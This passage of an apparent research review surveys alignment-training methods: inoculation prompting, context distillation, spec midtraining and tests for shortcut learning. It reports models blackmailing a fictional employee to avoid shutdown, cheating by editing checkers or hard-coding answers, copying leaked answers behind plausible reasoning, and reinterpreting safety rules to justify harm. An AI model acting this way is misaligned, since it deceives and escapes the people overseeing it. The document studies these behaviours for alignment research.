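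In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on a shortcut much like the photo rule in the refund example. They trained a Llama model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the others always scored 2 or less. Then they tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. With the best wording, a training prompt saying that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. Prompts that named an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

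They also trained a model only on code that cheated by hard-coding the expected answer. With two of the four prompts that asked for such code, the model did better after training than before. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as not to use C#, helped much less, so the benefit doesn't come just from changing the prompt between training and use.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the behavior less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this with the score

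$$A(y)=\ln\pi_0(y\mid x,C_s)-\ln\pi_0(y\mid x,C_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $y$ is its response to the request $x$, $C_s$ is the context with the inoculation prompt and $C_0$ is the context without it. Suppose the data call for a cheating solution with probability 0.9. If the model gives it 0.01 without the prompt, the gap is $\ln(0.9/0.01)\approx 4.5$. If the prompt raises that to 0.5, the gap is only $\ln(0.9/0.5)\approx 0.6$. The difference of 3.9 is $A(y)$, the part that the prompt already explains.

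The same reasoning applies in reverse to Azarbal and colleagues' experiment. Their prompt led the model to think about tests, and because the prompt was then deleted, the student's weights had to change to produce those thoughts without it.

Tan and colleagues apply this idea to an earlier finding about insecure code. Models trained to write code with security holes often became hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations, but this happened much less if the training prompts gave an educational purpose for the code. The code was insecure either way, so the models' behavior in other conversations depended on the reason given for writing it.

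Azarbal and others also developed a version for reinforcement learning, called recontextualization. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes it as having the model write answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then train on them under prompts that permit it. This roughly reverses the perfect-labels experiment, and Tan and colleagues report that it can reduce cheating. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also notes that Anthropic has used inoculation to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, though in reinforcement learning it protects only partly against reward hacking.

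Inoculation may hide a behavior without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers used training data that could lead a model to identify as Adolf Hitler. After inoculation, no model did so without a system prompt, but 90% of answers did when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were more likely to bring a behavior back if they put the network in an internal state close to its state during training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that even a negated version of the training prompt often revived the behavior. These models seem to have learned to misbehave when a prompt resembles the training prompt, even loosely.

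### When a few bad outputs slip through

Most developers can't filter as carefully as Azarbal and colleagues did, and even a little cheating in the data can have a large effect. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by editing either file so that any answer passed. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, although no one had asked the model to cheat.

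The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded models for passing the check. Only two of eight models learned to cheat without first training on o4-mini's solutions. Several of the others learned to cheat when they trained on those solutions first. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated at first, but by the end of reinforcement learning it cheated on 96% of problems.

The model also cheated more on ordinary programming problems, where it couldn't edit the checker. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share in which it cheated rose from 3% to 38%, mostly by hard-coding expected answers. The model had therefore learned something more general than the trick in its training data.

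Removing the cheating solutions before training kept cheating near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles properly. So filtering by output worked here, though it had failed in the perfect-labels experiment. One likely reason is that o4-mini wasn't prompted to cheat, so its honest solutions probably contained less reasoning about how to get past the check. The students also came from different model families than their teacher, which would have weakened any subliminal effect.

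## Does teaching the reasons for a rule improve behavior in new situations?

Models trained on explanations of good behavior often behave better in unfamiliar situations than models trained only on examples of it. The best evidence comes from Anthropic. An independent team reproduced part of it, but also found that a little contrary training data can undo much of the benefit. It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reasons, because the data that contained them also differed in other ways.

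### Ten thousand refusals

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from across the industry in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmailed him.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of Claude. Three tests gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the tests.

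The researchers first trained the model on situations much like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of new dilemmas, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model turned down the unethical option. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehavior only to 15%.

Next, the researchers changed how the model wrote its responses by adding instructions about values to the system prompt. They again kept only the well-behaved responses, and they deleted the instructions before training. This is a form of context distillation. With the best instructions, misbehavior fell to about 3%, and increasing the data from about 30 million tokens to about 85 million lowered it to about 1%. Results were similar when the researchers cut several of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the amount of data doesn't explain why the instructions helped.

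The best instructions told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, work openly within established rules, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The instructions gave hardly any argument for these commitments, so the arguments came from the model, whose responses now discussed its ethics and values more often.

Two sample responses illustrate the change. Without the instructions, the model lists evidence that a rival repair system is dangerous before refusing to sabotage it. In a different dilemma with the instructions, the model reasons that altering performance data would falsify records, and decides to object openly to the unfair measure instead. Training on the first response may reinforce the reasoning that favors sabotage as well as the refusal. Something similar may have happened in Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner's experiment, where the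 model often wrote honest code after reasoning about how to pass a faulty test.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on well-behaved responses preceded by a prompt that told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and misbehavior fell by more. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, because the prompt makes good behavior less likely and so leaves more for training to change.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

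A model trained on near-copies of a test might learn to recognize that kind of scenario and behave well only there. Kutasov and colleagues therefore made a set of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold. It says the answer depends partly on why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests full automation only for minor measures that are easy to reverse.

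The advice data is quite unlike the tests, in which the model itself faces the dilemma and has tools it could misuse. Even so, training on three million tokens of advice improved the test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests.

Training on near-copies didn't reduce misbehavior on Anthropic's separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice got the best overall score on an older version of the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training. The two models also differ in other ways, which may account for some of that gap.

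To write the advice, Claude drafted a dilemma, revised it, and answered it under a prompt that encouraged responses in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. It then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution provided. Leaving out the revision of the dilemmas raised misbehavior only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error, but leaving out the final rewriting raised it to 19%.

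That 19% is informative because the unrewritten answers were also advice about ethical dilemmas, and they presumably gave some reasons. So neither the topic nor the mere presence of reasons can explain most of the improvement, and the rewriting must have added something important. But it could have changed the recommendation, the reasons for it and how carefully the answer treated the details, all at once.

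Researchers could isolate the effect of the reasons by removing only the justifications from the finished answers, keeping the recommendations and the length the same. They could also replace the justifications with equally fluent ones that don't support the advice. Wadhwa and colleagues did something similar when they scrambled rationales, and found that much of the benefit came from a few informative words. Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a test.

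### Learning the constitution from documents

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved because its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar setting it relied on what it had learned about AI from its original training text, including science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

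They tried to change these expectations with synthetic documents, which a language model writes to resemble ordinary training data. Some were blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts about the constitution. Others were stories about AI systems behaving well, with narration explaining the characters' decisions. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail and the constitution doesn't directly mention such scenarios. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

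A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared experimental models on how well they recalled facts about the constitution, how well they answered open-ended questions about values, and how often they blackmailed. Models that remembered the constitution better tended to give better open-ended answers and to blackmail less. They conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content".

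The word "somewhat" is appropriate because these models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, and a larger dataset could improve recall and behavior in separate ways. For example, descriptions of the constitution might teach the facts, while stories make good behavior by an AI seem more normal. Recall and behavior would then improve together even if the model never used the principles it remembered.

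The researchers also found that the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", which is evidence against full internalization. The difference persisted when later training included high-quality answers in line with the constitution, and even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model still doesn't fully identify with the Claude character. Such a model may have learned the constitution partly as facts about someone called Claude.

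### Deliberative alignment

In 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced deliberative alignment, another way to teach reasons. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, a reasoning model reads a request together with the relevant safety policies, then writes a chain of thought and a response. Developers remove the policies and train a student, which can be the same model or a weaker one, on the request, chain of thought and response. The original method follows this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

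Suppose the refund shop's model can read the instruction and writes, "Buyers of faulty goods are entitled to a refund. This kettle leaks, so it is faulty. Approve." Snell and colleagues sometimes kept only the final answer, but here the student has to produce all three sentences from the customer's message alone. Because it can no longer read the policy, it has to learn something about the policy's content.

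The student learns when to cite a rule and how to apply it in the training cases. If the policy only lists rules, the student may learn to cite them without learning what they are for.

### The same cheese, two different values

Training can also present the reasons before the examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between a model's initial training and its fine-tuning on examples of the intended behavior. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its spec, a document describing how it should behave, such as Claude's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec.

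To demonstrate the idea, Li and colleagues wrote a set of chats in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordability or because they favor American things. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same set of chats.

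The first model then preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the chats showed weaker versions of these values.

Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of how this could happen. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the assistant values affordability, $B$ the hypothesis that it favors America, and $D$ the cheese data. Then

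$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If both values predict the cheese preferences equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the data can't change the odds between them. A model that starts by treating affordability as four times as likely as patriotism will still do so after any number of cheese chats. The documents change the starting odds. The formula shows how identical examples can lead to different values, although training a network isn't the same as applying Bayes' rule.

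The shop could try the same approach. Its 100 past cases fit both the fault rule and the photo rule. A model that first read about why buyers of faulty goods are entitled to refunds might be more likely to learn the fault rule. The cheese documents made the intended value easy to learn, though, because they explicitly connected it to the preferences in the chats.

### From simple chats to email agents

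Li and colleagues then tested their method on dilemmas like the one with Kyle, in which a model working as a company's email agent finds out that it may be replaced. They wrote a spec about self-preservation for this test, explaining how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

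The examples for fine-tuning were simple conversations with no tools. To make data of this kind, a model answers questions with the spec as its system prompt, according to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), which reuses the procedure. As a baseline, Li and colleagues used fine-tuning based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, where the examples include a chain of thought. These are the average rates of misbehavior:

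| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative alignment baseline | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Combining the documents with fine-tuning worked much better than using either alone. The documents helped even when the later examples had no chain of thought. On both models, the documents followed by these examples beat the baseline, which used examples with a chain of thought.

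The table compares two ways of teaching reasons, because the baseline's examples also contained reasoning about the spec. It shows that explanatory documents can add a lot to worked examples, but not how well the same documents would work with only the explanations removed. The spec also addressed the main temptation in the test, so the test put a familiar subject in a new setting.

The advantage over the baseline may shrink with more data. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents did better than the baseline at every number of examples. When the examples included reasoning, Qwen3-32B trained on the documents matched the baseline with about a tenth as many examples, but with enough examples both approached zero misbehavior. The test was then too easy to distinguish them,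 so a harder one might still show an advantage for the documents.

### Explanations or more detailed rules?

Li and colleagues compared explaining a spec's rules with making them more detailed. They started with a spec of five rules and wrote two longer versions of equal length. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other divided each rule into many subrules. They used the same amount of training data for each of the three specs.

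Both longer versions reduced misbehavior. This weakens the claim that good behavior carries over to new situations only when a model has learned the reasons for it. More detailed rules cover more cases and show what the original rules mean. Someone who reads ten applications of "don't deceive users" may understand its purpose without reading an argument for honesty.

Explanations did work better against one kind of failure, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of responses with the short spec, 12% with subrules, and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2%, and 0%.

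This is some of the best evidence that the content of the reasons matters, because the two longer specs were the same length. The result also makes sense, since a rule against leaking company data leaves room for a clever exception, while an explanation that mentions this kind of self-serving exception rules it out. However, these figures describe how the models reasoned in writing, and misusing policy was only one of the ways they arrived at a harmful action.

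### An independent attempt

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, reproduced Li and colleagues' main misbehavior result. They didn't have all of the original training data and code, so they rebuilt the missing parts. In their runs with Qwen2.5, misbehavior was 6% with documents and fine-tuning, compared with 44% with fine-tuning alone.

The researchers then replaced some of the good fine-tuning examples with ones that went against the spec. When 2% of the examples were bad, misbehavior rose to 31%, and when 20% were bad, it reached 67%, the same as in the untreated model. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the examples were bad. At every proportion of bad examples, models trained on the documents still misbehaved less than those that weren't.

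The cheese result proved harder to reproduce. Baines and colleagues tried it on six models and looked for an interaction between the documents and the chats. Documents that praise American things might make a model more pro-American without any help from the chats. The original explanation requires the two together to do more than the sum of their separate effects:

$$T(\text{both})-T(\text{chats})-T(\text{documents})+T(\text{neither})>0,$$

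where $T$ is how strongly the model shows the value. Suppose the score is 0.50 with neither, 0.55 with the chats, 0.60 with the documents and 0.75 with both. The separate gains are 0.05 and 0.10, which would bring the score to 0.65, so the interaction is 0.10.

Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values, for a total of 12 comparisons. Six comparisons showed a clear positive interaction, one was borderline and five showed no reliable interaction. Llama, the model family in the original experiment, had the strongest interaction for pro-American values (0.16) but none for affordability. Baines and colleagues call the effects "small and inconsistent". They trained each model only once per condition, whereas Li and colleagues averaged four runs.

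### Reciting the charter and choosing the cheapest crew

Baines and colleagues also built a larger test in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. The dispatcher can follow a charter, which allocates work by qualifications and by how much work each crew has already had, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice of crew.

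When the two motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. So the documents determined how the models generalized from ambiguous examples, as Li and colleagues had found. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions with ones that favored profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

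A careful reader of the same data might also decide that the dispatcher cares about profit. Only the 164 decisions could distinguish the two motives, and they all favored profit. The other 8,028 examples fit both. Suppose each of the 164 decisions is only 10% more likely if the dispatcher cares about profit. By Bayes' rule, together they multiply the odds of that motive by $1.1^{164}$, or about six million.

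That can't be the whole explanation, because Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which 10% of examples favored each motive. The evidence in that mixture should roughly cancel out, but the effect of the documents still weakened. Developers also can't count on perfectly clean data in practice, as Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle experiment showed.

The model that stopped following the charter still remembered the rules and endorsed them in conversation about as often as the model that kept following them. This is a counterexample to the pattern in Kutasov and colleagues' recitation check, where recall and behavior improved together. A later round of training can change what a model does while barely affecting what it says about its principles.

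The same thing happened in another experiment, which used reinforcement learning with written reasoning. The model often used the charter in its reasoning, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in the documents, but still chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was not applying them.

They also tested whether the documents could teach rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Those examples depended on only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time after training on the documents and 19% without them. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses in general terms instead of giving worked examples.

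The result was worse with an invented programming language. In one set of runs with the largest model, fine-tuning on code that used four of the language's unusual rules raised the use of those rules from 76% to 91%. The use of four other rules, which had appeared only in the documents, fell from 75% to 50%. The model may have learned not to use these rules because the code examples left them out, much as Liu and colleagues' agents stopped calling for skills that never appeared in their training sessions.

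These results are limited evidence about teaching reasons, because the dispatch documents mostly taught a procedure and the motive of applying it exactly. A dispatcher couldn't work out from a general idea of fairness that the number of days since a crew's last job comes before its number of recorded deferrals. Nor could a programmer work out from a general principle that every line of code should end with two semicolons. A principle can only settle new cases that follow from it, so the experiments mainly show that models don't reliably apply rules they have read about but never seen in use.

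### When the examples never come

OpenAI got a mostly negative result from documents alone. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose the right action in a dilemma. A second copy was trained on documents about systems that chose the wrong action, and a third on neither set. The documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. All three copies were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning.

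On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed as expected. In more realistic chats, the copy that had read about good AI and the copy that had read about bad AI behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. When the copies worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. The researchers suggest that any discussion of the subject, good or bad, may make it more prominent for the model.

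This result is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that documents did little without examples of good behavior afterward. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. The stories also weren't about a spec that applied to the model itself. But the result makes it unlikely that reading explanations is enough.

### Good behavior can spread without added explanations

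Kutasov and colleagues found that training can improve behavior in new situations without adding reasons. In the same set of experiments, they took reinforcement learning tasks in which users made harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Misbehavior in the dilemma tests fell faster than with the original tasks, by a small but significant amount. The variety of the data seems to have helped, even though the training included no new explanation of why harm is wrong.

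In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits also improved behavior in areas the training didn't cover, and that the gains lasted under adversarial pressure. They rewarded the model's responses in realistic scenarios instead of training it on documents.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had found an even more efficient way to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After trying more than 50 methods in 60 hours, it chose just over 2,000 training examples made from simple templates or public datasets. Training on them closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety scores and perfect scores, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether the examples included reasons,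 so this is only a possible counterexample. It also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

Anthropic's researchers don't regard the problem as solved. In December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues reported their successes, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, since a method can beat the alternatives on several tests and still not work in many other situations.

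### What the better scores could mean

Results from Kutasov and colleagues support the claim that a model behaves better in new situations when its training text includes careful, varied explanations as well as good actions. The researchers conclude that demonstrations are not enough and that a model "must learn why that behavior makes sense", which is more than their results support. The model is trained to predict the explanations just as it predicts other text. This may teach it to weigh the considerations they describe. It may also teach the model what a principled assistant sounds like, and the model may then choose the actions such an assistant would usually take.

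Either kind of learning could carry over to the dilemma with Kyle. After training on advice, the model considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and a violation of privacy, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. Before training, models that chose blackmail also gave reasons, often that a shutdown would prevent them from serving their goal. In both cases the reasons fit the action that followed, but they don't show what produced it.

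Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain the mechanisms behind several of their findings. They don't know, for example, why documents about the constitution work better than chats with the same content. They also don't identify a principle inside the network or show that changing it would change the model's decision, as researchers have done with intermediate steps in much smaller models.

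## Which tests of behavior can separate a learned reason from a learned output?

No single test of behavior can separate a learned reason from a learned output, because a model's pass or failure on any test can have more than one cause. But a few tests together can rule out most of the shortcuts a developer should worry about. The developer can remove the support, restore it, make it false, or change the kind of question.

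### Remove the scaffold

The usual test is to run the student without its scaffold on new questions like those it was trained on. In the refund shop, a student that has learned to check for faults will keep deciding correctly once the instruction is gone, but so will one that has learned the photo rule, as long as photos still come with faults. A student that could already judge refunds before training will also pass, so the test needs a comparison copy trained without the scaffold, as in the experiments on people.

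Removal is a harder test for reinforcement learning with hints, because a model may solve the difficult training problems only while it can read the hint. In a common form of this training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training strengthens the ones that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to strengthen. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ attempts include both a success and a failure is

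$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

With eight attempts and a success rate of 1%, that probability is only 7.7%. If a hint raises the success rate to 50%, the probability rises to 99%.

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that gives a model its own hints only when all its attempts have failed. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), researchers put hints at the steps where the model gets stuck and withdraw them on a fixed schedule. Without hints, their model with 1.5 billion weights performed about as well on six math benchmarks as models with 32 billion.

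Some hints survive removal better than others. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a model that can't simplify an expression. "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a strategy the model might have found by itself, whereas telling it that $x^2-5x+6=(x-2)(x-3)$ does the critical step for it. They measure the difference with what they call hint reliance:

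$$\rho=\text{average of }\ln\frac{\pi(\tau\mid q,h)}{\pi(\tau\mid q)},\qquad\text{and they prove that}\qquad p\ge p_h\,e^{-\rho}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability of writing a solution $\tau$ to the question $q$, with or without the hint $h$, and the average is over the correct solutions it writes with the hint. The model's success rate is $p_h$ with the hint and $p$ without it. If the model succeeds 50% of the time with the hint, and the hint makes correct solutions five times as likely, the model must already succeed at least 10% of the time without it. If the hint makes them 1,000 times as likely, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.05%.

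Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write hints with low reliance. Models trained with these hints did better when tested without hints than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or with earlier kinds of hints. But a solution with low reliance is one the model was fairly likely to write without the hint. Training on it may make the model more reliable at using a method it already has, without teaching it anything about why the method works.

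### Put the scaffold back

A student that has learned what an instruction requires should have no need to read it again. If the shop returns its instruction about faulty goods to the prompt, a student that already follows the fault rule should make the same decisions as before. *When Context Returns* calls this property context invariance. For a request $x$, a scaffold $c$ and any response $y$, it requires

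$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\approx p_\theta(y\mid x,c).$$

A student with the photo rule might fail this test, because the instruction could prompt it to check for faults. It would pass if it ignored the instruction.

The researchers tested 14 combinations of model and task after on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own writing. In 8 of them, returning the scaffold lowered accuracy and overturned answers that had been right, which they call context-induced degradation. In some of the others the scaffold still helped, and in the rest it made little difference. These are six of the 14, in percentages:

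| Student and task | Correct without scaffold | Correct with scaffold returned | Right answers overturned | Overturned after training for invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Sokoban | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful-content labels | 78.5 | 78.2 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
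| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful-content labels | 73.8 | 77.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FrozenLake | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |

In the two games, the scaffold was advice on how to play. FrozenLake is about crossing a grid without falling into a hole.

The medical result is the most striking. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.0% without its prompt and 73.2% with it. Training raised the score without the prompt to 74.8%, so the model seemed to have learned everything the prompt provided. But adding the same prompt back lowered the score by 9.5 points. Chance variation between attempts can't explain the drop, because the model always gave its most probable answer.

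Chance could explain much of the 41.2% for FrozenLake, which comes from comparing one attempt with the scaffold to one without. A student that wins 63.8% of its games could lose as many as 36.2% of its earlier wins on a second attempt with the same prompt. The fall in its overall win rate, from 63.8% to 52.6%, is better evidence of harm. This student won slightly more often before training (65.6%), so it may not have learned the advice.

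The loss covers only the student's behavior without the instruction, so putting the instruction back in the prompt may apply its effect twice. Suppose the original model refuses a doubtful request 27% of the time, and a strict instruction raises that to 73%. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the instruction moves the model from −1 to +1. Training builds the same shift of 2 into the weights. If the instruction is then put back and adds another 2, the student reaches +3 and refuses 95% of the time, even though its behavior without the instruction would match the teacher's perfectly.

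If so, failing the test doesn't show that the student learned a shortcut. The student could have learned the right considerations and still give them too much weight when the prompt repeats them.

### Training a model to pass

*When Context Returns* also offers a remedy, a penalty added to the usual loss:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets its strength, usually 0.5. Training treats the probabilities without the scaffold as fixed and pulls the probabilities with the scaffold toward them. The penalty limits how much the scaffold can matter. If the average divergence over a whole response is 0.02 nats, returning the scaffold changes the chance of a right answer by at most $\sqrt{0.02/2}$, or 10 percentage points, on average.

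The penalty reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 settings, and by an average of 7.2 points across all 14. Accuracy without the scaffold usually stayed the same or improved. Training the student to match the teacher both with and without the scaffold worked less well in the one setting where the researchers tried it.

They also looked for a change inside the network. They had Qwen3-4B write a response to each of 16 Sokoban puzzles without the scaffold, then fed the same responses through the network with and without the scaffold. They compared the hidden states using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In the original model, the states diverged from the middle layers onward, and ordinary distillation only reduced the difference. After training with the penalty, the similarity stayed above about 0.997 in every layer.

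But a model that ignores its prompt would produce the same result. Suppose the shop's student checks for faults when given the instruction and otherwise follows the photo rule. The penalty would train it to follow the photo rule with or without the instruction. It would then pass the test, but the shop could no longer correct it by giving the instruction, which had been the easiest way.

Something like this may have happened in the last row of the table. After training without the penalty, Qwen3-1.7B's win rate on FrozenLake rose from 73.4% to 86.5% when the advice was returned. After training with the penalty, it fell from 74.5% to 70.1%. The gap shrank mainly because the student no longer benefited from the advice.

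Context invariance is therefore much better evidence when nobody has trained for it. A developer who wants the benefits of the penalty could still get some evidence from the test by putting the instruction back in the prompt, either reworded or with an extra clause, such as a rule about postage, to check that the student still responds to its prompt. The evidence on the penalty is also preliminary, because each experiment used a single random seed and the hidden-state comparison covered one model on one task.

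### A returned prompt that changed almost nothing

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, November 2026) reports a case in which putting the prompt back did no harm. Frontier models edited a smaller model's weights directly, without gradient descent. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon received 16 worked solutions to grade-school math problems and had to make Qwen2.5-1.5B solve such problems with no help in its prompt.

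The edits raised the model's accuracy from 40.8% to 59.1%, averaged over four runs. The original model did about as well (59.0%) when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". With that phrase added to their prompts, the edited models scored 58.4%. This average change was small, but individual runs changed by between −5 and +2.5 points on 200 problems.

This doesn't contradict the medical result. The edited models already wrote out their reasoning in 99.6% of responses, so a phrase prompting them to reason could change almost nothing. The phrase also wasn't a scaffold that training had removed, because the editors received only worked solutions that never mentioned it.

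In a counterexample from the same paper, putting a single example back into the prompt lowered the accuracy of every edited model by 5 to 18 points on simpler tasks, such as naming a country's capital. According to Skianis and Likas, this happens because the edits respond to the format of a prompt without examples, and adding even one example disrupts that format.

### Make the scaffold false

Suppose the shop had trained its student on files that included an earlier clerk's decision. To test the student, the shop could enter "refuse" as the clerk's decision on the file of a customer whose kettle leaks. A student that judges the fault should still approve the refund, while one that copies the clerk will refuse it.

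Testing with a false hint can expose copying that removing the hint misses. A student might be able to judge faults on its own but copy the hint whenever there is one. It would pass a test with no hint but fail one with a false hint.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (*Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, 2025) used false hints to identify models that had learned to copy. They trained models on math problems with reinforcement learning and leaked the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights learned to copy the number and failed when it was wrong or missing. The model's written reasoning often looked plausible. In one example, a mistake partway through led it to the leaked answer.

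They then looked for a way to detect copying without false hints, by measuring how much of its reasoning a model needs. They cut the reasoning short at several points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the average reward. With $R(u)$ for the reward after a fraction $u$ of the reasoning, the score is

$$\int_0^1 R(u)\,du.$$

A model that copies might earn 0.9 at every point, for a score of 0.9. One that solves the problem might earn 0.1 after none of its reasoning, 0.1 after a quarter, 0.2 after half, 0.5 after three quarters and 1 after all of it, for a score of about 0.34. Wang and colleagues flag a response as copied if its score is higher than the model's average score before training.

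This worked much better than having a larger model read the reasoning. They compared the two using F1, which equals 1 when a detector finds every case and raises no false alarms. In a test that mixed problems with and without leaked answers, their measure scored close to 1 in math, and the larger model scored about 0.7. In programming, their measure scored 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

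The researchers list several weaknesses. A model that keeps writing after it has found the answer will get a high score without copying anything. On multiple-choice questions, a model may guess early and use its reasoning only to justify the guess. They also expect that a model trained to lower its score would learn to hide the copying until the end of its reasoning.

The measure also can't distinguish copying from successful internalization. Deng and colleagues' multiplication models needed no written steps, so they would have reached the right answer at the first cut. An early answer suggests copying only if there was something to copy, and even then we need a false hint to find out whether the model copied it.

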